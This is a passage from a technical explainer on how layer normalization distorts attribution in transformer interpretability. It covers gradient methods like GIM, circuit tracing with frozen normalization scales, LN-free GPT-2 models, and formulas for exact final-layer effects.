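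The softmax in attention is one plausible culprit. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, consider a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the same information. Lowering one attention score shifts attention to the other position, so the output stays the same, although lowering both would change it. With $s_j$ for the attention weight on position $j$ (not a normalization scale) and $g_j$ for the output's sensitivity to that weight, the gradient for the score $a_j$ is

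$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

It vanishes when all positions that receive attention are equally useful, even if they are all very useful. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined. They did not study models without layer normalization, so the link to Baroni and colleagues' result is a guess.

### How newer methods treat the scale

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, treats the scale as a constant only in the backward pass, so the model runs normally but the gradient leaves out how each component would change the scale. GIM also corrects for the softmax problem and for double counting where two factors depend on the same input.

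To see what freezing contributes, they removed it from GIM and used the method to rank the words of an input by importance, with five models and six datasets. If a ranking is good, deleting the top words should change the model's output a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little. Without the frozen scale, the average score for keeping only the top words was worse in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average score for deleting them was worse in 22, equal in 2 and better in 6, and 5 of those 6 came from Qwen-2.5 3B. So freezing usually helps to find the words behind a prediction. These tests didn't measure whether a method can find the components behind the model's confidence.

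Anthropic's circuit-tracing method goes further and freezes the scale throughout. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLP neurons with more interpretable units called features and graphs how they influence one another on a single prompt. It fixes all attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values for that prompt, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, which represent whatever the features fail to reproduce.

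On that prompt, the frozen model's logits match the original's exactly. Ameisen and colleagues caution that the frozen model may still use different mechanisms, so they perturb features in the original model and check whether the results agree with the graph. They also acknowledge that the graph doesn't show how features influence attention patterns. It also doesn't show how features influence normalization denominators. A feature that wrote into the null space would have almost no connection to any logit, so it could be removed when they prune nodes with little influence on the output. Perturbing the feature could still reveal its effect if they let the normalization scale change and looked at the whole output distribution.

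*DifFRACT* (2026) applies this approach to image-generating diffusion models. It stores the LayerNorm denominators from one run and holds them constant while tracing a feature back to its causes.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead reports results with and without freezing. It looks for backup heads, which take over when a model's main name-copying heads are ablated. Ablating the main heads also changes the scale, so other heads' contributions could grow without any of them taking over. The search is scored by AUC, the chance that a known backup head ranks above another head. The AUC was 0.941 in the unmodified model, 0.983 with the scale frozen at its original value, and 0.978 with the subtracted mean frozen as well. With the scale frozen, the known backup heads' contributions still grew 81% as much, so rescaling enlarged the backup effect but did not create it.

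### LN-free models as stand-ins

Heimersheim proposed a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalization as a model organism, a simple system that researchers study in place of one they can't yet analyze. Its advantage is that the credit assigned to each component equals that component's exact effect, so the credits add up correctly and each one is accurate.

It is less certain whether findings from the LN-free model carry over to the original. Heimersheim did not know, but was encouraged that other interpretability tools transfer between related models. Baroni and colleagues describe the models' internals as similar but not identical. Their patching experiment offers some support for transfer, though only on one simple task, since the pattern of important layers and positions looked much the same in the original, the control and the LN-free model.

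Heimersheim also argued that freezing the scale in ordinary models probably hides little of importance, because the model adapts so easily to losing normalization. The 49% error and the entropy neurons are both evidence against this. The original model's collapse when its layers are frozen doesn't prove that frozen-scale analysis fails, because the collapse came from giving every token the same average scale. An analysis of one prompt instead uses the scale the model computed on that prompt. It reproduces the prediction perfectly and goes wrong only when it estimates what would happen if a component changed.

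LN-free models suit questions about content, such as which heads copy a name, which neurons promote a particular word, or how information travels between positions. They also let researchers test whether normalization causes a given error in a method's results. A researcher who finds a circuit in an LN-free model should ablate the same components in the original model and in the fine-tuned control, to check whether the circuit existed before normalization was removed.

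Models with normalization removed can't be used to study how the original model regulates confidence through the final scale or why the first token's vector grows so long, because removing normalization eliminated both effects. They are also a poor guide to the original model's calibration or its behaviour on unusual text. Even for questions about content, removing normalization solves only part of the problem because, as Baroni and colleagues point out, the attention, softmax and MLP nonlinearities remain.

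### What researchers can do with an ordinary model

For the final layer, a researcher can compute exact effects without retraining or rerunning the model. The first step is to find the new scale $s_{-}$ by replacing $v$ with $-c$ in the earlier formula for adding a vector $v$, which requires only one dot product and one length. Substituting $s_{-}$ into the formula for $E(c)$ then gives the exact effect. For mean ablation, the researcher subtracts only the difference between $c$ and its average over many texts.

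The result is more informative when it separates a component's direct contribution from its effect through the scale. For the null-space vector, these are 0 and −0.95 on the first token, so the vector works entirely through the scale. For the head in the example, they are 0.3 and −0.1, so the head mainly promotes a token directly and has a smaller effect through the scale.

A second quantity restores some of the convenience of a sum. Because $r$ is the sum of all components' outputs, each component's share of the squared scale,

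$$q(c)=\frac{r\cdot c}{\lVert r\rVert^2},$$

adds up to 1 over all components, if we ignore the tiny constant $\epsilon$. In the example, the null-space vector has a share of 34%. Listing this number next to the logit credits would flag components that direct logit attribution overlooks. A negative share means that the component cancels part of what the others wrote. The share does not reveal whether the component's activity varies, so a high value is a reason to run an ablation, not a substitute for one.

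The choice of what to measure matters as much as the treatment of the scale. Many studies report only the difference between two logits. Suppose three tokens have logits of 5, 5 and 1, and a component raises the scale by a factor of 1.233. The difference between the first two logits is zero before and after, so even an exact calculation would show no effect. But the entropy rises from 0.74 to 0.77 nats because the third token becomes more likely. Measuring entropy as well would reveal this change.

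Recomputing the final scale doesn't account for the other normalization layers, of which GPT-2 Small has 24. A component in an early layer changes the scales in the normalization layers after it, and no short formula gives the combined effect. To measure that effect, the researcher has to rerun the later layers twice, once with all scales free to change and once with all of them frozen at their original values. The difference between the two runs includes everything later layers do in response to the altered scales, so it measures the influence of normalization as a whole and can't be assigned to any single layer.
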